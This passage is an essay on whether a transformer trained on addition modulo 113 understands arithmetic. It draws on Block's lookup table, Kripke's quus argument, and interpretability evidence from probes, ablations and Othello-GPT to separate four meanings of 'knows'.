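The comparison with lookup tables goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described an imaginary system that mimics intelligence by storing a huge table of inputs and outputs. The system would behave correctly but, on the usual reading of the example, understand nothing. A table covering every possible conversation would be far too large to build, but a table for addition modulo 113 fits in a small spreadsheet, and no test of its answers could distinguish it from the trained network.

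Testing on held-out pairs rules out one kind of lookup table, a record of the training pairs. But it doesn't show how a network gets its other answers, and the Clock, the Pizza and the kernel machine of Mallinar and colleagues all pass it. The test isn't possible for a network trained on the whole table, as one of He and colleagues' was. The timing of generalisation doesn't help either, since Levi and colleagues found a late jump in accuracy in a model whose method never changed.

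Ablations show that Nanda and colleagues' network computes its answers rather than looking them up, since a store of separate answers would not depend on waves at a few frequencies. Researchers still disagree about where in such networks the multiplication happens, but both sides describe a computation.

Part of the network nevertheless works like a lookup table. Millière and Buckner point out that the embedding matrix in effect memorises a rotation for each number. Similarly, a network that multiplies by adding logarithms has stored a logarithm for each residue. People do something similar when they add long numbers on paper, since they remember the sums of single digits and work out the rest. Unlike Block's machine, which stores an entry for each pair of numbers, the network stores one for each number.

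### Plus or quus?

Even if the network computes its answers, one can ask which rule it follows. Saul Kripke raised this question about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so they should have answered 5.

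The person's past answers all fit both rules, so some other fact has to determine which one the person was following. Kripke considers several candidates, including a rule in the person's mind, a disposition to give the sum, and a machine whose operations embody addition, and argues that none rules out quus. A mental rule, for example, can be interpreted in a quus-like way. The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and full access to their own mind, so better evidence would not remove the doubt. The doubt is about whether any such fact exists.

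During training, the network could realistically compute something like quus instead of addition. The 3,830 training pairs don't determine the answers to the other 8,939, and the number of different tables that fit the training data has more than 18,000 digits. A network that has only memorised its training pairs computes one of the wrong tables, which agrees with addition on those pairs and differs on most of the others.

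After training, researchers can check all 12,769 pairs in seconds. If every answer is right, this rules out any quus-like table, because there is no unchecked pair on which it could differ from the correct one. People's past answers can't rule out such alternatives in the same way, because they cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sums.

The doubt remains for inputs that the network cannot receive. A person who understands addition modulo 113 can say that 200 + 300 gives 48, but the network has no tokens for numbers above 112. Its answers fit the rule "add and keep the remainder", but they also fit a rule that gives 5 whenever an input is larger than 112. Kripke makes the same argument about people by redefining quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to have a disposition to add.

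Knowledge of the circles doesn't remove this doubt. If researchers added a token for 113 to the vocabulary, they would have to choose its place on the circles. The network would treat it as 0, which is correct, if they put it where 0 is, but would treat it as 5 if they put it where 5 is, and nothing in the trained weights favours either place.

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Kripke that adding is more natural than "quadding", which requires doing something different when the numbers get big. Researchers can look in a network for a similar exception, a component that treats some pairs in the table differently from the rest. Finding no such component for pairs outside the table shows little, because no input could have activated one and training had no reason to produce one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's critics also doubt that his idea of naturalness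 applies to mathematical functions at all.

Kripke's argument is harder to avoid when a network makes mistakes. If it gets nine of the 12,769 pairs wrong, its outputs fit two descriptions. It could be adding with nine errors, or computing a slightly different table perfectly. The mechanism may support the first description, for example if all nine errors occur where the signal from the circles is weakest. But the mechanism explains only which answer the network gives. Many readers of Kripke think that a fact about meaning must also determine which answer a speaker ought to give, although others reject this requirement. Training sets a standard for correct answers on the training pairs by penalising wrong ones, and the researchers' table sets the standard for all other pairs.

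### Four meanings of "knows"

People who say that a network knows modular addition may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The modulus 113 network |
|---|---|---|
| It gives correct answers to unseen pairs | A test on held-out pairs | Yes |
| Its internal structure matches the operation | Spectra, fitted formulas, or probes with proper controls | Yes, circles at a few frequencies |
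| It uses this structure to produce its answers | Ablation or patching | Yes, though some of the steps are in dispute |
| Its symbols refer to numbers | Some connection between the symbols and numbers beyond the table | No evidence |

One of these claims can be true of a network when another is false. The unused sixth frequency in the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network fits the second claim but not the third. In the middle of training, the same network already relied on the key frequencies, but most of its answers to unseen pairs were still wrong. At that stage, someone could reasonably say it had learned how to add but could not yet do so reliably.

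Millière and Buckner illustrate the gap between structure and use with the example of throwing the letters of a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word. According to the theories of representation they draw on, a pattern of activity represents something only if the pattern carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. Probes test only whether the pattern carries the information.

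The circles can misrepresent a token's place in the addition table. If researchers swapped the input embeddings of 50 and 51, the network would give 52 as the answer to 50 + 1. But a relabelling that preserves the table would leave every answer correct, so the circles can't misrepresent which non-zero residue a token stands for.

Some authors who seem to disagree are discussing different claims. Beckmann and Queloz base their case for principled understanding on the first three claims, while Bender and Koller's argument that form alone cannot give meaning is directed at the fourth, so both could be right about this network. Freeborn says that a model can be about its target, but only in the minimal sense that its internal states vary with the target and support predictions. When the target is the addition table, the network can meet that condition without referring to numbers.

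### Which claims can researchers support for larger networks?

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Benchmarks bear on the first claim only if the questions are new to the model. Researchers choose the training pairs for a modular addition network, so they know which pairs it has not seen, but a language model's training data may include the test questions. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than reported on programming problems that were not in its training data.

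A score on new questions can also misrepresent what a model has learned. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests of whether someone can tell that another person has a false belief, but its scores fell sharply when a researcher made small changes to the questions. A mistake on a benchmark doesn't show that a model lacks the ability in question, either. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, can add correctly in a question about months but then name the wrong month.

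Probes can support the second claim, that the model has a matching internal structure. To support the third, researchers have to change that structure and check whether the output changes accordingly. The clearest example outside arithmetic is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes could read the state of each square from its activity. When researchers changed this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could not arise in a real game.

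The results are less clear-cut for models that work with ordinary sentences. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, language models processed texts about liquids in beakers. The researchers combined a model's internal activity from two texts, each describing the emptying of a different beaker, so that the combined activity implied that both were empty. The model's next sentences were consistent with two empty beakers more often than without this change, but not always. This suggests that the model has an approximate record of the beakers' states and makes some use of it.

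Interventions on a large model also don't show how much a mechanism contributes to the model's overall behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from stored text and shortcuts to general procedures. For example, researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the argument's content can outweigh it. A model may therefore contain a correct procedure and still answer a given question by other means. Nanda and colleagues ruled this out for their network by removing everything except the proposed mechanism. Nobody can yet do the same for an ability as broad as arithmetic in a model that does thousands of tasks. The closest result, Feucht and colleagues' finding about the 28 neurons in Llama, covers only addition and a single MLP layer.

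Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success does not justify trusting a language model as we trust people who rely on a few general principles. Freeborn similarly treats the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found as partial understanding, because they capture real patterns in arithmetic that don't fully generalise. This view is reasonable for the mechanisms that researchers have examined, but they have examined only a small part of a model's arithmetic, so it is a weak basis for judging the whole.

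None of this evidence bears directly on the fourth claim. The argument that a language model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text is about the words' history, which no benchmark or probe can test. Freeborn also warns against confusing whether language models understand language with whether this gives them an understanding of the world. A model could track the grammar and use of number words very well without being able to track quantities.

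### Understanding what, and how well?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest replacing "Does it understand?" with an answerable question. They propose specifying the system, then the target, then the kind of understanding in question. Before giving a verdict, they would check whether the evidence fits that kind of understanding and narrow the claim if it doesn't.

The system could be a single trained network, a whole class of networks, or a network together with its tools or the people who use it. Nanda and colleagues' most detailed evidence concerns one trained network, so it supports claims about that network better than claims about transformers in general. Many different targets also go by the name of addition:

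| Target | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The sums modulo 113 | Correct answers from a general procedure |
| Laws such as a + b = b + a | The answers obey them, with little sign that the network learned them separately |
| Addition with another modulus | Nothing, since the network has no input for the modulus |
| Adding and comparing quantities | Nothing, since the table contains no information about size |

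Which of two networks understands arithmetic better also depends on what "better" means. On a model-based view, understanding is deeper if it rests on more basic principles. Newton understood the planets better than Kepler because Newton's laws explain Kepler's. On an ability-based view, understanding is deeper if it supports better performance or a wider range of tasks. A modular addition network understands arithmetic better than a language model that relies on heuristics on the first view, because one principle covers its whole task, though that task is tiny. The language model understands it better on the second view, because it can add, subtract, multiply and divide, though its methods may have less in common.

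If a definition is flexible, people can wait for the results and then choose whichever meaning lets a favoured system pass. Chen, Grimm and colleagues' procedure reduces this risk if people fix the meaning before they look at the results. Chen, Grimm and colleagues do not say which meaning is correct, but suggest choosing one to suit the purpose. Performance may matter most for a system people use as a tool. The system's internal model matters more if people want to learn from how it works, as researchers do with modular addition.
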